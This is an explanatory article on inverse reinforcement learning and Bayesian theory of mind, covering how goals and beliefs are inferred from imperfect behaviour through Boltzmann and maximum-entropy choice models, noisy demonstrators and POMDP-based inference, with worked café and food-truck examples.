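# Inverse reinforcement learning with Bayesian theory of mind: inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

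## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and why a model of the mind is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL instead infers the reward from the behaviour. This helps when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down, as is true of most everyday tasks, such as scrambling eggs. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps. A model fitted to 110 million trips estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by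 16 to 24 per cent.

Wants are only one cause of behaviour. For example, someone may cross town to a café because they don't know it closed last week. An observer who assumes that people always know the facts and choose the best action will misjudge what this person wants, and will also misjudge people who slip, forget or plan badly. Bayesian theory of mind is an attempt to avoid these mistakes. The observer models how beliefs and desires produce actions, including errors, and then infers the beliefs and desires together. Many papers call the watched agent the "expert", even when it errs. "Demonstrator" is more neutral, and "observer" means the person or program that does the inferring.

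### A walker and two cafés

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the components of a repeated choice problem. For example, a walker at a street corner might choose between a café right there and a better one at the end of a canal path, which is open on any given day with probability 0.8.

The states are the places the walker can be: the corner, the path, the near café, the far café, and the far café's locked door. The actions at the corner are to enter the near café or to take the path, and the only action on the path is to go on. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, so going on along the path leads to coffee with probability 0.8 and to the locked door with probability 0.2. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.) The reward function gives each state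 and action a number for how much the agent wants it. If coffee at the near café is worth 5 to this walker and coffee at the far one is worth 8, going on along the path is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, shrinks a reward for every step of waiting.

A policy is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. To find the best policy, the walker needs the value of each action, meaning the total discounted reward to expect after taking it:

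$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here *R* is the reward, *P* the transition probability, and *V*(*s'*) the value of the next state if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. The near café has value 5. The path gives no immediate reward and 6.4 one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76. This is higher than the near café's value, so the walker should take the path.

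### The same walk, many wants

Now remove the reward from the list and let an observer watch the walker take the path every morning. What does the walker want?

Stuart Russell posed the general problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) reproduces his formulation, in which an observer has to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer is given measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards, a problem they called degeneracy.

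Many different rewards fit the walker's behaviour. Rewards of 5 for the near café and 8 for the far one explain the daily trip along the canal, but so do 0 and 1, or any pair in which the near café is worth less than 0.72 times the far one. The walker might also care nothing for coffee and like the canal. Even the silly answer that the reward is zero everywhere fits the data, because every action then has value zero and is therefore optimal.

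Ng and Russell described the whole set of answers exactly. For rewards that depend only on the state, write *R* as a column of numbers, one per state, and label the actions so that the observed action in each state is *a*₁. Then *R* fits the behaviour if, for every other action *a*,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The inverse matrix times *R*, on the right, gives the value of each state to an agent that keeps behaving as observed. The bracket on the left compares where *a*₁ leads with where *a* leads. So the condition requires only that no departure from the observed behaviour leads anywhere better, and *R* = 0 meets it trivially. To pick one reward from the set, Ng and Russell suggested the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This is a sensible convention, but there is no particular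 reason why the walker's preferences should match the reward it selects.

### Weighing the explanations

An alternative is to keep all the candidate rewards and assign each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) did this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to identify a single reward.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a walker's preference from the path they take. Suppose that one walker in four prefers the far café and the rest prefer the near one, and that walkers head for their preferred café nine times in ten and for the other one time in ten. The first proportions are the prior, which is what the observer believes before seeing the walker act. The second give the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action under each hypothesis. A stranger takes the canal path, which leads to the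 far café. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for "prefers the far café" and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for "prefers the near one". Rescaling these to sum to one gives the posterior, 75 and 25 per cent. If the stranger takes the same path the next day, the probability that they prefer the far café rises to about 96 per cent.

The one-in-ten figure matters because, if walkers never slipped, a single odd trip would eliminate a hypothesis for good. Ramachandran and Amir made the chance of an action grow with its value, at a rate that reflects how much the observer trusts the demonstrator to choose well. Such a rule is called a choice model, and the inferred goals depend heavily on its exact form. They also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, not exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. The fixed policy lets the observer multiply the probabilities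 of separate choices.

Ramachandran and Amir's framework also shows that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm uses an implicit prior. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, under which most states are likely to have rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may represent it badly.

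Their experiments used randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated, imperfect demonstrators. One was a learning program stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did. These imperfections were mild, though. The learner had come reasonably close to optimal behaviour, the method assumed that everyone involved knew the true transition probabilities, and no demonstrator acted on a mistaken belief about the world.

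### How psychology arrived at the same place

Russell's statement of the problem included the agent's sensory inputs, which affect what the agent could have known. When researchers translated the problem into Markov decision processes, they left out these inputs and, with them, the question of what the demonstrator believed, which psychologists have always had to consider.

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's mental states, including what they want, know and assume. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. She is scattered, so you think she may have lost track of time. Then you remember that the coffee shop has a second branch next to her office, and realise she is probably waiting for you there. You still think she wants to meet you, but you have changed your estimate of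 where she believes you are meeting. You could not have inferred where she was by adjusting only your estimate of her reward function.

Psychological research had run alongside the machine-learning work for years. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) already treated understanding other people's actions as inverting a probabilistic model of rational behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives a fuller account. Inverse planning means running a model of planning backwards, from actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them, and Baker and colleagues gave IRL as another name for it. They added a test against people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot, introduced to them as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused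 partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

One comparison shows why the model has to include planning. In both versions, the dot walked around a wall. When the wall was solid, viewers at that stage rated two of the goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they rated one of the two less likely after the same movements, because an agent heading there would have gone through the gap. Only a viewer with some idea of how agents choose routes can learn from the route the dot didn't take. The inverse-planning model that best fitted this experiment, which allows goals to change along the way, reproduced the pattern. The experiment used a toy setting and a small sample, but its ratings covered 99 different animations, so the model was tested against many cases.

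Baker and colleagues gave their agents full sight of the maze, so the agents' beliefs about it could not be wrong. Economists, who developed closely related methods for estimating preferences from sequences of choices, call this kind of assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust list it among the strong assumptions that make estimation possible. It is harmless for a maze seen from above, but not for a café out of sight around the corner. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their model jointly infers what an actor wants, believes and has perceived from how the actor moves.

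In 2019 Jara-Ettinger presented the two traditions, IRL and theory of mind, as one. The reward function represents a person's desires, the model of the world represents their beliefs, and inferring mental states means recovering both from behaviour. This goes further than Ng and Russell, who inferred only the reward. The correspondence is inexact, however. Different research groups have interpreted the reward function as a person's goals, as desires, or as intentions tied to one situation. A single number per state also poorly represents the preferences of someone who likes coffee with sugar but neither of them alone.

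### The general formula

With both traditions in view, the whole problem fits on one line. Let *R* be the demonstrator's reward function, *b* its beliefs about the world, and *m* its way of planning: how far ahead it looks, how often it slips. Given the states *s* that the demonstrator was in and the actions *a* that it took,

$$P(R, b, m \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, R, b, m)\;\times\; P(R, b, m).$$

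The left side is the posterior, the probability of one complete explanation of the behaviour. The product is the likelihood: how probable each action would be for an agent with those wants, those beliefs and that way of planning. The last factor is the prior, how plausible the explanation was before the observer saw anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the observer still has to rescale the results so that they sum to one. (If the demonstrator learns along the way, *b* has to include how its beliefs change.)

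A walker at the corner from the earlier example enters the near café. In this version of the example, half of all walkers prefer the far café, with the same rewards as before (5 for the near café and 8 for the far one), and half have the opposite tastes. Four in five know that the far café is usually open, but one in five, whatever their tastes, think it is shut half the time. For a walker who prefers the far café but thinks this, the path to it is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6, so the near café looks better. If walkers still take what looks best to them nine times in ten, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance that this walker prefers the near café. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the opening hours would put that chance at 90 per cent. If the walker does prefer the far café, a mistaken belief is more than twice as likely as a slip to explain the choice.

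Existing methods differ mainly in which parts of the formula they hold fixed. Ramachandran and Amir assume true beliefs and a fixed way of planning, and infer only the reward. Wei, Zeng and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also fix the way of planning, but infer both the reward and the demonstrator's internal model of how actions change the world, which may be false. Haochen Wu and colleagues, in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023), apply the idea to teams whose members guess at one another's goals.

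When more parts of the model are left free, different combinations of them can explain the same behaviour. At the corner, the far café affects the walker's choice only through the product of its reward and the believed chance that it is open. A reward of 8 with a believed chance of 0.8 therefore produces exactly the same walks as a reward of 16 with a believed chance of 0.4. Wei and colleagues describe the general problem that, without some constraint, an observer cannot distinguish a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic picture of the world. More data of the same kind does not help, so the observer has to rely on the prior to distinguish them.

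### Two things called robust

Papers in this area often describe a method as robust, and the word covers two different achievements.

In one sense, a method is robust if it still recovers the right goal when the demonstrator slips, plans badly or believes something false. Ramachandran and Amir claim a modest form of this robustness when they note that their method does not need an infallible expert.

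The other concerns the learner, a program that has to act on the inferred reward. Wei and colleagues work with a fixed set of recordings and no simulator of the real environment. Their learner will eventually reach situations that the recordings do not cover, where its model of the environment is a guess and a plan can look excellent because the guess is wrong. They call a method robust if the learner still performs well despite this, with little data and in conditions that differ from the recordings.

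Inferring a person's goals and beliefs correctly doesn't guarantee that a robot trained on those inferences will perform well. An observer might work out that the walker wanted the far café and was wrong about its opening hours, yet train a delivery robot that fails when the canal floods, while another robot might cope with the flood even though its designers had the walker's preferences backwards. In Wei and colleagues' method, accurate inference and good performance even conflict somewhat. The learner performs well when the observer assumes in advance that the demonstrator has a highly accurate model of the world, and that assumption leaves the least room for discovering that the demonstrator was mistaken.

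## Noisy choices: how likely an action is, given a goal

People make small mistakes more often than large ones, so a fixed one-in-ten chance of a slip is unrealistic, although it keeps the arithmetic simple. Someone choosing between two almost equally good cafés will quite often pick the slightly worse one, but hardly anyone walks past a good café to reach a terrible one. A choice model should therefore make an action less likely the worse it serves the person's goal.

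### The Boltzmann model

Most work on IRL uses the Boltzmann choice model, which borrows its formula from physics. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action. Only differences in value matter. The walker at the corner values the canal path at 5.76 and the near café at 5, a gap of 0.76, so the walker takes the path on 68 per cent of mornings if β = 1 and on 91 per cent if β = 3. If coffee at the near café were worth only 1, even the walker with β = 1 would take the path 99 per cent of the time.

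The formula also rules out the trivial answer that the reward is zero everywhere. An agent with no preferences would choose at random, so the chance of it taking the same one of two turnings thirty mornings in a row would be about one in a billion.

Choices can look noisy because the observer cannot see everything that influences them, such as a craving for cake or a friend who is in town. Economists derive the same Boltzmann formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them given these hidden influences. Rawat and Rust explain that if the influences follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look to the observer as if they follow the formula. Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the noise as the demonstrator's errors. Behaviour alone rarely shows which interpretation is right, and the two support different models of how people value the future.

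### Hard values and soft values

The value *Q* in the formula includes future rewards, so it depends on how the agent will act later. Ramachandran and Amir used optimal values, calculated as if the agent will choose perfectly from the next step on. These are often called hard values because the calculation takes the maximum over the next actions. Their demonstrator may make a mistake at any step, but it never plans for its own future mistakes.

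Maximum entropy IRL starts from whole routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average counts in the data. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some routes for no reason in the data. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

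$$P(\text{route}) \;\propto\; e^{\,\theta \cdot f(\text{route})}$$

where *f* is the list of feature counts and θ the list of weights. To fit the weights, a program raises the weight of any feature that real drivers use more than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any they use less, and stops when the counts match. At that point the model's routes earn the same average reward as the drivers' routes, whatever the drivers' true weights are, as long as the reward really is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

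Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference from the Bayesian approach with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. With hard values, both roads out of A have the same value, so the model predicts that half the drivers take the separate road and a quarter take each of the other routes. The maximum entropy model predicts a third for each route. The hard-value model also predicts different proportions when the same three routes are driven in the opposite direction.

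The maximum entropy model can also work step by step, with a different kind of value. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived it for worlds where chance affects what happens next. The 2008 method handled chance only approximately. The new version makes each action's probability depend only on what has happened so far, since nobody can choose today's action in the light of tomorrow's luck. With β and a discount factor written in, the result is the soft Bellman equation:

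$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

The only change from the ordinary calculation is in *V*, where the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. In the example of the three routes, suppose β = 1 and each route is worth *r*. The separate road has value *r*. The shared road leads to two routes, so its value is log(*e^r* + *e^r*) = *r* + log 2. The extra log 2 makes drivers twice as likely to take the shared road as the separate one, so each route has probability 1/3. As β grows, the extra value shrinks towards zero and the soft values approach the ordinary ones.

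Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 model on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, whose trips covered more than 100,000 miles of a network with over 300,000 road segments. They fitted the weights of 22 features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The most likely route under maximum entropy shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 per cent for the hard-value model and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The gain over the hard-value model is small for the single best guess but larger for probabilities. On a geometric average, the maximum entropy model gave the actual routes nearly three times the probability that the hard-value model did.

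Whether soft values describe people better depends on what the noise stands for. The log 2 bonus makes sense if drivers respond to hidden influences, since a driver with two routes still open is more likely to find one that suits the day. It makes much less sense if the noise stands for slips, because someone who makes random mistakes gains nothing from having more options. The soft model's predictions also depend on how the map is drawn. Splitting one road into two identical parallel lanes on the map would make the model predict more traffic in that direction, although nothing had changed for the drivers.

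Assuming either kind of noise in people's choices works much better than assuming none. In the 2010 work, Ziebart and colleagues simulated five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. A rival method looked for a cost function that made the recorded flights optimal, but none existed, and the resulting controller flew badly. Measured by the true costs, the controller built from the maximum entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

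### Sampling rewards

A Bayesian observer needs more than one best-fitting reward. The posterior covers every possible list of rewards, one number per state, and nobody can add up so many possibilities directly. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, instead wanders through the space of rewards and spends more time where the posterior is high:

1. Pick a random point on a grid of possible reward lists and work out the optimal policy for it.
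2. Propose a move to a neighbouring point, chosen at random.
3. Compute what the current policy would be worth under the proposed rewards. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy the values are a linear function of the rewards.
4. Check whether any action now beats the one that the policy prescribes. If so, repair the policy, starting from the old one. A few rounds usually suffice, since the rewards have barely changed.
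5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two points. If the proposal is more probable, move there. If it is, say, a third as probable, move there with probability one third and otherwise stay.
6. Go back to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward lists along the way.

Step 5 uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the constant that makes the posterior sum to one cancels out. Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the computation, since a naive sampler would solve the entire planning problem again for every proposal. The method still scales poorly to large problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler with much simpler computations at each step, which scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous spaces.

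### Overrating the demonstrator

Whichever values the observer uses, someone has to choose β. Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for café A or café B. Each step towards A is worth one unit more than the alternative if A is the goal, and one unit less if B is. At β = 1, a walker who wants A would step towards A with probability *e*/(*e* + 1) = 0.73, and one who wants B would do so with probability 0.27, so after seeing one step towards A, the observer gives A a probability of 0.73. At β = 3, the observer would give A a probability of 0.95 after the same step.

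If the walker wanted B and the step was a slip, both observers now favour the wrong café, but the one who assumed the walker was more reliable is much more confident about it. Watching several steps only partly fixes this. If the walker's true β is 1, there is about a one in eight chance that most of the first five steps went the wrong way. In that case, an observer who assumes β = 3 will be at least 95 per cent sure of the wrong café.

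Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that this asymmetry is general. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. They therefore advise guessing low when in doubt, which is safer even though the observer needs more data to reach the same confidence.

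They also estimated β from data. In simulated grid worlds, the person first pursued four known reward functions, giving five pieces of feedback on each. The observer chose the β that best explained this feedback, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the feedback was very noisy, estimating β this way did far better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true β.

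### Strong wants or steady hands

Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to keep the calibration simple, and note that an observer could instead average over the possible rewards. Known rewards also help because an observer cannot separate β from the size of the rewards from choices alone. If every reward is multiplied by ten, every value *Q* becomes ten times as large. Dividing β by ten then restores the product β*Q*, so the probability of every action stays the same. The same holds for soft values. A walker with rewards of 5 and 8 and β = 1 behaves just like a walker with rewards of 50 and 80 and β = 0.1.

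An observer who sees someone choose consistently can't tell whether the person cares a lot or is just careful. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out of their equations and let the size of the rewards determine how random the behaviour is. This convention works well for predicting routes, but it doesn't justify concluding that, of two people, the one with the larger fitted rewards wants coffee more. A prior that favours rewards of a certain size will produce an estimate of β, but that estimate comes from the prior rather than from the behaviour. Calibrating β on tasks where an experimenter sets the goals does measure it, provided people pursue their own goals just as reliably.

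The same limit weakens a guarantee that Ramachandran and Amir gave for their sampler, PolicyWalk. They proved that, with a uniform prior, it gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires a cap on rewards that shrinks as the number of states grows. They argue that this is no real restriction, because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards changes the choice probabilities unless β rises to compensate, and the number of steps in the proof grows exponentially with β. So the guarantee covers the easy case, in which the data do not favour any reward very strongly over another.

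### Errors that average out and errors that don't

In the example with two cafés, the observer's log-odds in favour of A are β times the difference between the number of steps towards A and the number towards B. If slips are independent and the walker steps the right way more than half the time, this difference grows in proportion to the total number of steps, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root, so the correct steps eventually outweigh the slips. Even an observer with a badly wrong β therefore settles on the right café, although it may be confidently wrong before then.

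Now suppose that the walker prefers B but heads for A every time for the same reason, such as a false belief that B has closed. These errors don't cancel out. Ten steps at β = 1 give odds of about 22,000 to one in favour of the wrong café, and further steps make the error worse. The observer multiplies the probabilities as though each step were independent evidence, but all ten result from the same mistake.

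*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare observers who knew how a demonstrator was irrational with observers who always assumed Boltzmann noise. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent settles for a small reward nearby because it cannot see a much larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

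Lowering β gives some protection. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved inference even when the simulated people had systematic biases. But their observers used only five pieces of feedback, and the protection weakens as data accumulate. At β = 0.1, ten misguided steps yield odds of less than three to one for the wrong café, and a hundred yield the same 22,000 to one as before. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly criticises the use of a single fixed β when training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, because it treats all deviations as uniform random noise. The paper proposes varying β so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. This works only if the observer can tell which answers those are.

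Another approach is to model errors as persistent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions. If a person turns left at a corner where right is better, the observer then expects another left turn there with higher probability. The model predicted people's behaviour as well as models trained by imitation on far more human data. But it was built for predicting and working with people, and an observer can predict a habit well without knowing whether it reflects a preference or a mistake.

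### Demonstrators of uneven quality

Data often come from many people, some much better at the task than others. One remedy is to find the bad demonstrations and discount them. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) gave every action its own reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that plays the role of β. Their prior is based on a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak and long tails make most reliabilities likely to be close to 1 but allow a few near 0. A Gaussian distribution has thinner tails, which make reliabilities near 0 less probable, so bad actions keep distorting the inferred reward.

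Their program uses its current estimate of the reward to estimate how reliable each action is. It then re-estimates the reward with PolicyWalk, giving unreliable actions little weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

In a grid-world test, a tenth of the trajectories were nearly random and the rest were good but slightly noisy. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL or a version with a Gaussian prior, and was also better at spotting the nearly random ones. The data favoured the method because the simulated agents followed the same kind of choice model that it assumes. A second test used more than 3,000 taxi trajectories on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. A tenth of the training trips came from taxis with no passenger or from drivers making obvious detours. The method again did best, both at predicting ordinary trips with passengers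 and at picking out the empty taxis.

The drivers of empty taxis had a different goal, though. They were looking for passengers, not making mistakes, and they count as noise only because Zheng and colleagues wanted to know how drivers get to a destination. The method discounts behaviour that is rare and hard to reconcile with the rest. It would not correct an error that most drivers share, and if only a few drivers knew a good shortcut, it might discard their routes.

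Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a choice model altogether. For each demonstrator *k*, the observer declares a bound ε*ₖ* on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward *r* is feasible if it respects all the bounds:

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

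Here *dₖ* lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator *k* spends in each state taking each action, so *r* · *dₖ* is the demonstrator's average reward, and the maximum is over all possible ways of behaving. Each new demonstrator can only rule rewards out. A bound of 0.1 is meaningful only if the rewards have a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require them to add up to one.

Their two-action example shows how the feasible-set method differs from maximum entropy IRL with a fixed β for each demonstrator. One good demonstrator nearly always picks the right action, and many bad ones always pick the wrong one. Under maximum entropy IRL, enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one, even if the observer gives each of them a tiny β. In the feasible-set method the bad demonstrators have no effect, because their declared bound is so loose that it excludes nothing.

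Kim and colleagues give a similar counterexample for methods that learn from rankings. The observer is told that one excellent and two middling demonstrators are each better than a bad one, and the best-fitting reward favours what the middling ones mostly do. This example is less damaging to those methods because it omits the comparison between the excellent demonstrator and the middling ones, and adding it would reverse the result. In practice, such rankings may be unavailable, particularly when demonstrators are good at different things.

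Their main experiment has that structure. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares with twenty portals, each demonstrator knew about one portal and took the best route that didn't use the others. Kim and colleagues then measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward, so zero is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators don't use any given portal, so a method that fits the pooled data learns not to use it either. When each successive demonstrator instead knew about more portals, until the last knew all twenty, the shortfall fell to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL and 0.002 with the feasible-set method.

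The pattern held when they trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The feasible-set method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL. Kim and colleagues left ranking methods out of the reported experiments. They say these methods did worse in the grid world and need an ordering that the data did not contain.

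However, someone has to supply the bounds, which exclude the true reward if they are too tight and exclude almost nothing if they are too loose. Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for every demonstrator and suggest tuning the value when it is unknown. Even good bounds never exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, so the method also looks for the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline.

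Each demonstrator in the portal experiment is unaware of nineteen of the portals but plans perfectly for the grid without them. None makes random mistakes, and the bound measures only how much reward they lose by not knowing about those portals.

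## False beliefs and wrong models of the world

In Kim and colleagues' portal experiment, an observer who knew which portal each demonstrator had heard of could have explained every detour exactly. People act consistently on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. They may be wrong about the state of the world, such as which cafés are open today, or about how their actions change it, such as how far a car will slide on ice.

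Suppose that a walker passes café A, which is open, and enters café B. The observer starts with even odds on which café the walker prefers, and gives a 0.4 chance that the walker believes A is closed. A walker who prefers A and thinks it is open enters B with probability 0.1, and any other walker does so with probability 0.9. There are four possible combinations of preference and belief:

| Prefers | Believes A is | Prior | Chance of entering B | Product |
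|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | open | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| B | closed | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A | open | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| A | closed | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.66, and the two rows in which the walker prefers B contribute 0.45 of that, so the probability that the walker prefers B is 0.68. An observer who assumes that the walker knew A was open would put that probability at 0.90. In the same table, the probability that the walker thinks A is closed rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

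Watching for longer doesn't establish whether the walker prefers B or has a false belief. If the walker goes to B ten mornings in a row and never learns anything new, the probability of a preference for B rises only to 0.71, because a lasting false belief explains ten visits as well as one.

### Acting on what one can see

The 0.4 chance of a mistake in this example should depend on what the walker could see. If A's lights were on and its door was open as the walker went by, the chance might be only 0.05, and the probability that the walker prefers B would be 0.87. So the observer needs a model of how the walker forms beliefs.

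The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary decision process, but the agent never sees the full state directly. After each action it receives an observation *o*, such as a glimpse of a window, and *O*(*o* | *s'*) is the probability of that observation in state *s'*. The agent's belief *b* assigns a probability to every state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

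$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o\mid s')\,\sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the world may have changed since the last step, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the observation. The earlier walker thinks the café at the end of the canal is open with probability 0.8, but its windows look dark from the corner. Suppose they look dark on 10 per cent of the days when the café is open and 70 per cent of the days when it is closed. The walker's belief that it is open falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) = 0.36. The canal path is now worth 0.9 × 0.36 × 8 = 2.6, so the walker chooses the near café, which is worth 5.

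To plan, the agent treats its belief as if it were the state:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b',a')$$

Here *b'* is the belief that the agent would hold after observing *o*. Under this formula, looking before choosing can have a higher expected value than choosing immediately. If the walker thinks the far café is equally likely to be open or closed, the path is worth 3.6 and the near café 5. Suppose the walker can first spend one step checking the opening hours on a phone. If the far café is open, the path is worth 7.2, and if not, the near café is still worth 5. The average is 6.1, or 5.49 after discounting for the extra step, so checking is better than either alternative. An agent who already knew whether the far café was open would not check, so an observer who sees an agent check can infer something about that agent's beliefs.

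Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two states. Exact solutions are infeasible for most problems that aren't small, so programs use approximations such as a grid of sample beliefs.

### The food trucks

The best-known experiments on Bayesian theory of mind are about searching. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student who leaves an office to look for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

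People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. A student who liked Korean food best would not have walked past the Korean truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the Lebanese truck. The student must have hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building. Walking all the way back to the Korean truck also shows that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

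Baker and colleagues' model reaches this conclusion by inverting a POMDP:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one combines a reward for every truck, on a scale from −20 to 100, with an initial belief about what is in the hidden spot.
2. For each hypothesis, compute approximately how valuable each action would be under each belief the student might come to hold. Every step costs one unit, so a detour has to be worth the walk.
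3. Follow the student along the path. At each point, work out which parts of the campus are in the student's line of sight, and update the hypothetical belief accordingly. The model allows a small chance that the student overlooks something visible.
4. Multiply the probability of the hypothesis by the Boltzmann probability of the student's next action.
5. At the end, average over all the hypotheses to estimate how much the student likes each truck and what the student first believed.

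Sixteen people from an MIT subject pool watched 78 such animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had originally expected to find in the far spot. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 animations that ran to the end, because participants found the ones that paused midway confusing. The model's estimates correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings of desires and 0.76 with their ratings of beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

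Two simpler models did worse. One assumed that the student knew where every truck was, and its correlations were 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. The other assumed that the student's initial belief never changed, whatever the student saw, and its correlations were 0.61 and 0.39.

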